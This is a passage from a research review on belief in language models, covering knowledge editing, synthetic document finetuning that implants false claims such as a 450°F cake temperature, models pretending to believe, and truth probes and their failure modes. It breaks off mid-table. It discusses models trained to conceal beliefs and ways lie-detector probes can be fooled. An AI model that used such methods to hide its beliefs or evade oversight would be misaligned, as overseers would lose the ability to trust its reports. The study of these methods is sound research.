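In *ThinkEval*, Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) searched more persistently for the old fact. They used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama 3 8B, and the edit was a complete success by the standard measure. They then tried 100 chains of questions that had led from Harry to Hogwarts before the edit. For example, one can ask which house Harry belongs to and, when the model says Gryffindor, ask which school Gryffindor is part of. After the edit, 80 of the 100 chains still led to Hogwarts.

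Indirect fact recovery measures how well chains of related questions still lead to the original answer after an edit. A chain's score is the product of the rates at which the edited model gives the original answer at each step, divided by the same product from before the edit. If a model always gave both original answers before the edit, and now says Gryffindor every time but links Gryffindor to Hogwarts only 80% of the time, the chain scores 0.8. The overall score is an average that gives shorter chains more weight. In the Harry Potter case, two-step chains scored 0.81 and five-step chains 0.40. The direct question scored 0.20, so the old answer hadn't disappeared even when the model was asked for it directly.

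The test shows that the model's answers don't fit together. If Harry is in Gryffindor and Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts, it is odd for him to attend only Ilvermorny. But each question in a chain is separate, so the test doesn't show that the model itself concludes that Harry went to Hogwarts.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that an edit changed what the model believes. Over 1,406 chains, ROME's overall score on Llama 3 8B was 0.13, compared with 0.51 for AlphaEdit. But the model kept about 69% of its former accuracy on surrounding facts after ROME, compared with 89% after AlphaEdit. A chain can fail because the model has forgotten what Gryffindor is, which wouldn't mean that it now believes Harry went to Ilvermorny.

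### Where a fact seems to be stored

Old facts might survive an edit because the editor changed the wrong part of the model. If so, edits should work best in the layers where causal tracing locates the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J stated correctly. They traced each fact, edited it at various layers, and compared where tracing had located it with how well the edits worked.

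The tracing results had almost no relationship to how well ROME edited a fact. In the layer that ROME edits by default, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked well at nearly every layer, including layers far from where tracing located the fact. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with other editing methods and with tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never added more than about 3 percentage points to the variation explained.

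They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others, and that many layers could store a given fact even though only some do. This undermines an argument Meng and colleagues made for their account of storage, that ROME worked best near the places their tracing had picked out on average. Tracing may still correctly show where a model carries information about a fact, but a successful edit doesn't show that the editor found and replaced the stored belief.

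This matters to a representationalist because an edited model could give the same direct answer with different representations inside it. It could contain the original representation of Seattle and an added signal for Paris that overrides it whenever someone asks directly, or it could contain no clear representation of either city. The experiment used short English prompts and a 6-billion-parameter model, so larger models may behave differently.

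### Corrections given in the prompt

A simpler way to update a model is to state the new fact in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues did this by putting "Imagine that" before the edit at the start of the prompt. With LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. When the new fact is in the prompt, later tokens can draw on it through attention, and the edit doesn't depend on one particular key.

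Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, used a benchmark called TRACK to test corrections on harder problems. It has 500 questions on recent facts from Wikidata, 500 on programming and 500 on mathematics. They broke each question into the facts it requires, asked a model about each fact ten times, and put any it didn't know into the prompt. To pass, the model had to get the right answer with reasoning that used every required fact.

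With the correct facts, Qwen3 1.7B's pass rate on the Wikidata questions rose from 4.5% to 83.6%, and GPT-4.1 mini's rose from 22.9% to 70.8%. Llama 3.2 11B's hardly improved, from 12.5% to 13.1%. Corrections helped much less with programming, where GPT-4.1 mini's pass rate rose from 35.9% to 36.8%. Models often had trouble using the facts in these tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini included all the required facts in its reasoning 77% of the time but passed only 40.6% of the time, usually because its program didn't work.

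Irrelevant facts made some models much worse. When the prompt contained the missing facts for 500 questions instead of one, Qwen3 1.7B's pass rate on the Wikidata questions fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1 mini's stayed at 70.8%. These are all fairly small or older models, and the best models of 2026 would probably do better. Even so, a model that ignores a correction in the middle of a task may have failed to find it in a long prompt rather than kept its old belief.

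Success also needs interpretation, since a model that reasons well from "Imagine that the Space Needle is in Paris" is following an instruction, and a person can work out the consequences of a story without believing it. Consistent use of a claim is therefore better evidence of belief when nothing in the prompt frames it as a supposition. TRACK presents its facts as corrections, but a model could still treat them as assumptions for the task.

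### What else should have changed

All these tests depend on knowing what else should change after an edit. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that this is often unclear. If a model is edited to treat Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau as compatriots, the edit doesn't determine whether both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. If the model's answer about Obama's nationality stays the same, that isn't necessarily an error.

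The Harry Potter edit has the same problem. Harry might not be in Gryffindor, Gryffindor might be a house at Ilvermorny, or Harry might have attended both schools. The model's answers conflict, but the edit doesn't determine which to give up. The WALL-E example is even stranger because James Watt was an eighteenth-century engineer. If that edit were true, much of what the model had learned about Watt, or about film, might be wrong.

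Hase and colleagues list twelve problems, and eight of them bear directly on belief. Four concern what a model ought to believe after an edit:

- **Background beliefs.** The right conclusion from new evidence depends on what the model already believes, which researchers rarely check.
- **Many possible worlds.** As with Obama and Trudeau, an edit can be true in several ways.
- **Complete corrigibility.** Researchers may want to be able to change any belief, but nobody can say what follows if the moon is made of cheese.
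- **Missing context.** An edit comes with no source or supporting evidence, so a model has no way to judge whether to trust it.

The other four problems are about whether the model has beliefs that an editor can change. It may simulate many different authors, in which case it isn't clear whose belief the edit changes. It may be more like a database, which has no aim of being consistent. Even if it has beliefs of its own, a few steps of training on one sentence may not engage any process it has for revising them. A model can also express 80% confidence through its probabilities or by writing "I am 80% sure", and an edit may change one without the other. The remaining problems are mostly about building good benchmarks and how much computation to spend on keeping a model consistent.

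This objection is much weaker where the consequences are clear. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's sibling in every version of the story. Hase and colleagues also built a case where the right response is known exactly. They trained a small model on statements about a made-up world where, for example, the place a person studied affects which jobs they are likely to have. They used a separate statistical program that followed the rules of probability to calculate what the model should conclude from each edit.

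In one case, the edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University, which made "politician" her most likely occupation. The edited model gave the new university but didn't update her occupation. When an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the model got the edited fact right every time but answered the related question correctly 1% of the time. The model had only 83 million parameters, and a larger one might do better. But these failures are real errors, because the test specified both how strong the new evidence was and what followed from it.

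### What an edit shows about belief

An editor could probably produce something very like the cake model, one that answers 450°F to most wordings of the question but whose oven programs still use 350°F. Someone who had only the direct answers couldn't distinguish it from a model whose recipes, programs and comparisons all fit 450°F. So a direct answer is weak evidence of belief when nobody has checked anything that depends on it. A few rewordings add little, because editing a single key can be enough to change the answers to all of them.

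An edited model's failures don't show how often an unedited model would fail in the same way. ROME searches for a vector that produces one particular answer, and it is designed to limit other changes. In ordinary training, a well-known fact appears in many texts, often together with its consequences. A text that says the Space Needle is in Seattle may also mention Washington State or the 1962 World's Fair. Answers learned this way have more chances to become connected to one another than an edited answer does.

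Edited facts differ from trained ones in degree, since ordinary training can also leave facts isolated. The models that learned about Daphne Barrington couldn't reverse what they had learned, and those that learned about Russ and Hay couldn't combine their facts without writing out the steps. How a model learned a fact may therefore affect how much its direct answer reveals about what it believes. Slocum and colleagues found that training on many documents that treat a false claim as true implanted the claim more deeply than AlphaEdit did.

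## Facts implanted by training on synthetic documents

A model learns most of its facts by predicting text that takes them for granted. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) implants a false claim in much the same way. Researchers have one language model write thousands of documents that treat the claim as true, then train another model to predict them. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant 24 false claims, including the 450°F cake temperature. They then measured belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge when the model uses it, when the claim is challenged, and in the model's activations.

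### How the training works

SDF starts from a "universe context", several paragraphs describing the false world. In the world of the cake claim, professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F, use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. Hase and colleagues pointed out that an edit leaves open what else should change, and this detail helps with that problem. For example, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, the description can specify whether a year is still the same length.

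A language model then lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, comes up with specific documents of each type, and writes and revises them. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents for each claim, averaging about 500 tokens, for roughly $80. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of every synthetic document. The model being trained didn't have to predict the tag, so it could learn to bring up the claim after the tag rather than everywhere. Without these precautions, models mentioned the implanted subject far too often in loosely related conversations.

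Models began to adopt most claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. When all 40,000 texts were paraphrases of the universe context, and so less varied, models answered direct questions about as well as after normal SDF but used the claim much less in other reasoning. So training on synthetic documents can also produce a model that gives the new answer without connecting it to much else, as editing a single fact often does.

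The claims fell into four classes of plausibility. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

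The cake claim counts as egregious. Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which claims would be implanted from the probability that the model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions before training on the synthetic documents. On most tests, this probability explained around 60% of the variation between claims. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was less predictive.

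The researchers implanted the claims one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B and compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each claim, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they broke the universe context into single-sentence facts and edited those into the model.

### Using the claim in other tasks

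Three tests checked whether models used a claim when nobody asked about it. Downstream tasks included writing the program for a smart oven. Questions about causal implications concerned something the claim would affect, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. The link to the claim was less direct in Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a chain of assumptions. One task was to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out, and therefore on how hot they run. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a model trained on the cake claim used 450°F in such an estimate.

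Another claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that fit the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked the models to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The SDF model attributed demand for these programmes partly to brain scans from a scientist who exists only in the universe context. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave an estimate without mentioning the scans or the Fibonacci claim.

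SDF and prompting did well on these tests overall, though less well on egregious claims in the downstream tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false world or the real one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses, so the scores cover only answers that clearly fitted one or the other. High scores for events after the cutoff also mean less than they seem to, because the real events were surprising and the untrained model often favoured the false versions already.

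Other researchers have found it harder to get models to use what SDF teaches them. In *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, report that their models often recalled implanted facts when asked but ignored them in later tasks. For instance, a model might learn that EU regulators prefer defensive programming but not apply this when reworking a TypeScript program. Writing documents about that exact situation helped, and in some experiments they also dropped the tag and the web pages.

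These changes help get a model to act on a claim, but they weaken the test. If the training documents already describe what to do in the test task, success no longer shows that the model can apply the claim in a new setting. The failures, like failed two-hop answers, are also poor evidence that the model disbelieves the claim.

### Challenging the claim

Slocum and colleagues next tried to get the models to retract their claims. In one test, they wrote in the system prompt that the model had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The SDF model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed, 52% to 48%. The model that had been given this claim in a system prompt and the AlphaEdit model now answered correctly that voters had rejected the amendment.

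In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. SDF models often argued back, citing details from the false world. The prompted Kansas model defended its story for a while, then conceded that the story was "indeed problematic". Across the 24 claims, SDF models mostly kept asserting the false claims under both kinds of pressure, except for some egregious ones, whereas prompted models often abandoned theirs.

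A model can defend a claim stubbornly without understanding it deeply. When the researchers pointed out facts that contradicted an implanted claim, SDF models often replied with vague remarks about nuance that let them accept both. Stronger evidence had more effect. In one set-up, the model searched the web and found a detailed account of the real world, which substantially reduced its acceptance of the false claim. But a model without SDF training that found an account of the false world changed its answers about as much for most types of claim. Both results probably reflect how readily these models accept search results more than how weakly SDF had implanted the claims. We would also expect a model that believed the claim to change its answer after reading good evidence.

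Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and told it to examine its knowledge critically. They varied how long it reasoned, for example by asking for up to 30 steps or by telling it to think for anywhere from five seconds to a full working day. The model changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. On the cake question, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. The researchers caution that current training may not teach models to question what they have learned, so this result may not hold for future models.

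### The gravity case

Doubling the distance between two objects cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter under Newton's actual law, but to an eighth under the false inverse cube law. The model trained on the false law is the clearest example of one model treating the same claim in two ways, because it used the law in physics problems but flagged it when critiquing a passage.

In the critique test, a model first answers a question in line with the implanted claim. The researchers then tell it that a different model with some false beliefs wrote the answer, and ask what is wrong with it. Most SDF models failed to find the error when the claim was plausible. The Kansas model, for example, made a confused remark about a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. When claims were egregious, asking for a critique made models accept them much less often. In some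 cases, models were better at finding the error when told that another model had written the text than when told they had written it themselves.

One explanation is that SDF left the inverse square law in place, and the request for a critique made it available. On the fragmentation view, solving a problem and looking for errors are two elicitation conditions, and the model relies on a different law of gravity in each. But the model also learns from the request that the passage contains a falsehood. If it half accepts the inverse cube law, it could pick that law as the most likely error without having rejected it beforehand. A researcher could test between these explanations by telling the model that a passage of true claims contains a falsehood, then counting how often it rejects a claim it normally accepts.

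On either explanation, the model kept enough information about gravity to identify the false law as suspicious. That doesn't make its physics answers lies, because nobody gave it a reason to mislead, and it may not have been able to use that information while solving a problem.

### Standard and adversarial probes

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the models' activations represented the implanted claims as true. They trained their standard probe to separate true from false using 200 answers to simple questions unrelated to those claims, such as whether a named airline was a company or an artist. They then applied the probe to multiple-choice questions about each implanted claim. They counted the implant as a success only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the correct answer as false.

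SDF passed this test for most claims, though not for the most egregious ones. Prompting passed it too, even though prompted models often dropped the same claims when challenged. The probe may detect what the model is treating as true in the present conversation, which a system prompt can set and a later instruction can undo. Consistent with this, adding an instruction to answer from first principles lowered the probe's readings more for prompted claims than for SDF claims. If so, a prompted model could represent Kansas as having approved the amendment in one conversation even if that is not its default view.

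Implanted claims that pass a standard probe fall on the "true" side of that probe's boundary, but a different boundary could still separate them from real knowledge. Adversarial probing tests for such a boundary by including implanted claims in the probe's training data.

For this test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. Because both true and false facts were implanted, the probe couldn't succeed merely by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

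These probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed only SDF claims about recent events, including all of those set after the cutoff and three of the five set before it. Removing the implanted true facts from the probes' training data helped them catch more of the claims set before the cutoff, but they still missed every claim set after it.

Such a probe may detect something other than disbelief. Slocum and colleagues examined a related probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can interpret. Some of the features the probe relied on responded to false statements, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text did, so the probe may partly have been detecting claims that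 the documents had presented as surprising. This wording also made the implanted claims easy to find in conversation, because a model asked whether it had any surprising beliefs often stated the false claim.

SDF also has effects on a model that are unrelated to truth. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) implanted five false claims, including the one about cakes, and found that the models' activations became biased toward the subject of the implanted claim. Using fewer documents or adding more ordinary text reduced this bias, but also affected how far the models accepted the claim.

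An adversarial probe's failure to detect a false claim doesn't prove that the model believes it. The probe searches only for a linear boundary, and the information could be present in a more complicated form. For events after the cutoff, the model had also never learned the real outcome, so it had no earlier knowledge for the false claim to contradict.

### Pretending to believe

Someone who is only playing along with a claim will still use it in relevant tasks and repeat it when asked. Smith and colleagues therefore argue that synthetic document finetuning (SDF) does not solve the general problem of determining what a model believes. A researcher who has implanted a claim still has to check whether the model believes it, using the same methods as for any other belief and facing the same doubts about role-play.

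In one experiment, a copy of Llama 3.3 70B was trained on 10,000 documents claiming that honey spoils quickly. A second copy was not trained on the documents and was only instructed to pretend that the claim was true. Both were tested with two kinds of multiple-choice question, open questions, and a choice between full accounts of the false and true claims. The second copy scored 100% on all four tests and beat the trained copy. It still scored at or near 100% when its prompt also included a statement that it had been finetuned on something false.

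In ordinary use, nobody has told the model to pretend, so a direct question may still be a fair test of what it believes. The objection is stronger when researchers try to instil a belief, because their training might teach the model to play along without anyone noticing.

Slocum and colleagues ran a similar comparison and got a more encouraging result. Their pretending model did well on open and multiple-choice questions but poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. Their SDF models did not show this drop. Both experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, so their results probably differ because of the claims or the exact wording of the prompts. This is a reason not to rely on any single way of telling a model to be honest.

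A better way to expose pretence may be to use scenarios in which acting on the false claim would cause harm, which models learn to avoid. Slocum and colleagues wrote such scenarios. On subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the pretending model used the falsehood much less than the SDF model did. The person who ran the honey experiment tried the same idea with the claim that bleach is a good sports drink. The pretending model went along with it about 20% of the time, and the trained model did so less often. However, the trained model had not learned the bleach claim well, so its refusals are weak evidence about whether SDF can instil beliefs.

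Training can also teach a model to pretend. Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This reduced models' acceptance of only the egregious claims, although models could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked. But when they trained a model on conversations with instructions stating that the facts were false and that it should pretend otherwise, it no longer accepted the claims once the instructions were removed. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

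A role can also be the model's own identity. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 holds a false belief, such as a mistake about the biochemistry of lipoic acid. The documents made clear that the belief was wrong. The model asserted the falsehood more often when its prompt said it was Qwen than when it said it was Claude, and most often when told to role-play Qwen. It asserted the falsehood less often when the false belief could harm the user. The model may have taken the name in its prompt as an instruction to act like Qwen. Someone who tested it only as Qwen could have concluded that it believed the claim, so belief tests are worth repeating under a different name.

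Sturgeon and colleagues adapted Slocum and colleagues' tests to compare several ways of training Llama 3.3 70B to take on a character. They put a false claim in the model's mouth, asked whether it was sure, and separately checked whether it used the claim in other answers. The probe column shows how far the claims moved on a scale where 0 is typical of falsehoods and 1 of truths:

| Training | Shift in probe reading | Defended when challenged | Used in other answers |
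|---|---|---|---|
| Example conversations with a historical figure | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Fuller character training, including self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Training that makes a model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last two kinds of training produced fairly similar behaviour but quite different probe readings. The comparison is loose, because the historical characters defended outdated science and other beliefs of their time, while the 0.28 comes from claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities. Still, the example conversations gave the models a convincing character but did not make them stand by that character's claims. Asking "are you sure?" can therefore reveal some role-play that would go unnoticed in an ordinary conversation.

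### Training against the tests

In a follow-up from November 2026, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger tried to combine the convenience of prompting with the depth of SDF. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with each document preceded by its claim inside a tag. They then put a new claim in the tag and questioned the model. They counted a response as showing belief only if it followed the claim and never cited the tag or prompt as the source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the original model usually said where the claim came from, and only 9% of its responses counted as belief. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

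The trained model used the new claims nearly as often as an ordinary SDF model in some kinds of reasoning, but gave them up more readily when challenged. To look for hidden disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the model into words the model may be likely to produce. In the original model, the lens showed words such as "false" and "wrong" for false claims in the tag. In the trained model, it showed no more of these words for those claims than for true statements.

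Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen behaviour, to stop the model from mentioning the tag. This raised its belief scores further, to the level of ordinary SDF on some tests. But they warn that the model may have learned only not to mention its source, since the reward depended on almost exactly what their main test measured.

They also found a side effect of ordinary SDF that could make its results look better than they are. After training on a single false claim, models became much worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as an imaginary river. A model that accepts its implanted claim might therefore have become more credulous in general. The Jacobian lens gave some evidence against this, because words like "false" still appeared when an SDF model was given false claims other than the implanted one. A researcher can check for this directly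 by testing an SDF model on unrelated falsehoods as well as on the implanted claim.

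## Reading truth judgments from internal activations

Slocum and colleagues used probes to check whether an implanted claim had changed a model's activations as well as its answers. The evidence a probe provides about belief depends on how researchers built the probe, especially on the statements they used to train it.

### Building a truth probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, started from the idea that tracking truth helps a model predict text. For example, text that says the sun orbits the Earth often goes on to call this a misconception. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced the effect in a one-layer model trained on text that grouped true statements with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and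 only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions.

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics. For chemical elements, they turned a table of properties into true sentences, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by swapping in another element's value. They gave each sentence to a model, recorded the model's activations at one layer, and trained a small neural network to predict from those activations whether the sentence was labeled true or false. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning patterns specific to one topic.

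On average, these probes were right 71% of the time for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Showing OPT a few labelled examples and asking it directly gave only about 54% accuracy. Probes on OPT's last layer, which mainly serves to predict the next word, were right 64% of the time, compared with 71% for a layer about two-thirds of the way up.

Most later probes are linear. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) first looked for the activations that affect a model's judgment of a statement. They gave Llama 2 13B a prompt that ended "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", then replaced one activation vector at a time with the matching vector from a prompt about Toronto, for which the statement is true. Replacing vectors at the end of the statement moved the model toward answering "TRUE", so they trained their probes on the layer 15 vector for the full stop.

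A common way to fit a linear probe is logistic regression, which computes:

*p*(*x*) = σ(*θ* · *x* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Here *x* is the activation vector and *θ* is a list of weights, one for each number in *x*. Training looks for the *θ* and *b* that best predict the labels. Marks and Tegmark also used a simpler method, which subtracts the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones:

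*θ* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻

Suppose the true statements average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1). Then *θ* is (2, 0), and the midpoint between the averages is (2, 1). A new statement at (2.5, 4) differs from the midpoint by (0.5, 3), so its score is σ(2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3) = σ(1), or about 0.73.

Logistic regression and the difference of averages can give different directions. If an unrelated feature partly overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression tilts *θ* away from that feature. This helps separate the true training statements from the false ones, but *θ* may then differ from the direction in which the model represents truth. The difference of averages doesn't tilt, so Marks and Tegmark correct for the overlap separately when the test statements are of the same kind as the training ones. They use σ(*θ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*x*), where Σ describes how the activations vary within each class.

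In the larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false. The two sets of statements share almost no vocabulary, so the probes must rely on something more general than number words.

### Negation and other shortcuts

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a larger Llama model and found that most did worse than chance on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes still performed poorly when the training data included negated sentences from another topic.

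Marks and Tegmark suggest how a probe could do worse than chance. A probe trained on sentences like "Beijing is in China" might detect that Beijing and China are closely associated. The association is just as close in "Beijing is not in China", so the probe would call that true as well. In the early layers of Llama 2 13B, the direction that separated true from false was reversed for negated sentences, and the two directions aligned only in later layers. Training on statements together with their opposites made the probes generalise better.

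A probe trained to detect truth could instead be detecting how likely a text is. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on text that made no factual claims and ended with either a likely or an unlikely word. This probe was good at separating true from false Spanish sentences, where the true ones also tend to be likely. It did worse than chance on some sets where truth and likelihood conflict. For example, Llama 2 70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", although that ending makes the sentence false. Likelihood alone therefore can't explain how well the truth probes did.

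Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. In one test, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the candidate answers were "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which follows it but is wrong. A probe that has learned to detect instruction-following will score "[11]" higher. Another test used examples that rewarded false answers, which made a false answer more likely than a true one. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe passed all three after it was trained on elementary facts, with some answers that conflicted with instructions. The earlier probes were also linear, so they probably failed more because of their training data than because of their simple form.

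### Contrast-consistent search

All these probes need labelled statements, which people can't supply for questions they can't answer themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels:

1. Write each yes–no question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
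2. Record the activations for both versions. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and likewise for "No", to remove the effect of the words themselves.
3. Train a linear probe to give the versions probabilities of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, that make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. If a probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", its loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Assigning 0.5 to both gives a loss of 0.25. The final probability for "Yes" is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is 0.85 in the first case. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

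CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS could therefore still read information from UnifiedQA's activations that the model's answers no longer expressed. This result depends largely on UnifiedQA, because the wrong answers didn't lower the accuracy of most of the other models.

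But the loss can be just as small for features that have nothing to do with truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this for any yes–no property of the questions in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For example, a probe could give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when a question contains an odd number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. The loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0 in the first case and also 0 in the second, even though the probe has no information about the answers.

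The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe. That depends on which features are prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla 70B by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random after film reviews. Probes trained without labels then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the prompt stated the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues concede that these probes may only have detected whether the two opinion words in the prompt matched.

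In a subtler experiment, Alice always misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted her wrong answers for company texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to CCS's second step, which removes the most prominent difference between the two versions. The next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either.

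### Truth, judgment and context

A successful probe might detect what is true, what the model judges to be true, or what a text or speaker treats as true. All three agree on a sentence like "Paris is in France" in an ordinary conversation, so even perfect accuracy on such sentences doesn't show which one the probe detects.

Labels record what is true, which isn't always what the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The sentence is false, but a model may never have learned where Bissau is. If a model had learned that Bissau is in Congo, a good belief probe should score the sentence as true, and an accuracy test would count that as an error. So the probe that scores highest on accuracy may not be the best at detecting what the model believes.

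Context can also change a probe's score for a sentence. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how the score for a claim changes when a related premise comes before it. In one example, the question is whether New York's shortest period of daylight falls in December or June, and the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter. With one probe on Llama 2 7B, claims averaged 0.50 alone, 0.78 after supporting premises, and 0.24 after contradicting ones. The researchers had trained this probe only on sentences without premises, so the model itself seems to carry information from one sentence into its representation of the next.

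Irrelevant text also moved the same probe's score. Random characters in place of the premises moved it about as far, on average, as the real premises did, and unrelated premises moved it nearly as far. Training the probe on sentences with premises roughly halved these errors. If adding a sentence changes a probe's score, the change is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed its view, unless an irrelevant sentence changes the score much less.

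Schouten and colleagues also compared two versions of the model OLMo. In later layers, the version trained to follow instructions was more likely to treat earlier statements as true, even when they conflicted with its own assessment. This may help explain why a system prompt was enough to make implanted claims pass a standard probe.

Role-play separates a speaker's view from the model's usual one more sharply. Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer questions as 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They treated the ordinary assistant's view as the model's belief, and kept only questions the assistant answered correctly in all five samples. Many of the earlier probes failed to flag the characters' falsehoods. The probes did especially badly when true and false answers followed the same character prompt, so the prompt gave no clue about which answers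 were true.

Sturgeon and colleagues found that probe readings changed little when models played historical figures. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that the false claims in that experiment came from the user's side rather than from the model. The two studies also used different probes, so their results don't directly conflict. A probe that follows the flat-earther character has failed if a researcher wants to detect what the assistant would say outside the role, but it might be what someone studying the character needs.

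Probes also have trouble with models trained to conceal their beliefs. *Did you lie?* tested probes on 13 such models, whose hidden beliefs appeared in their written reasoning and affected other tasks. Probes that worked on models instructed to lie did much worse on these. A detector that read the written reasoning remained fairly accurate, at 0.82, partly because the test included only beliefs that appeared there.

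### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

The information a probe reads may be only a by-product of other computations. Researchers test whether the model uses it by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

Marks and Tegmark showed models statements about Spanish words and asked whether each was true or false. They shifted the activations along a probe's direction and measured how far this moved the model's answers:

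effect = (margin for shifted false statements − margin for false ones) ÷ (margin for true ones − margin for false ones)

The margin is the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If it averages −0.6 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones and 0.3 for shifted false ones, the effect is 0.9 ÷ 1.2 = 0.75. At 1, the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does genuine truths. They measured shifts from true to false in the same way. These are some of their results for Llama 2 13B:

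| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
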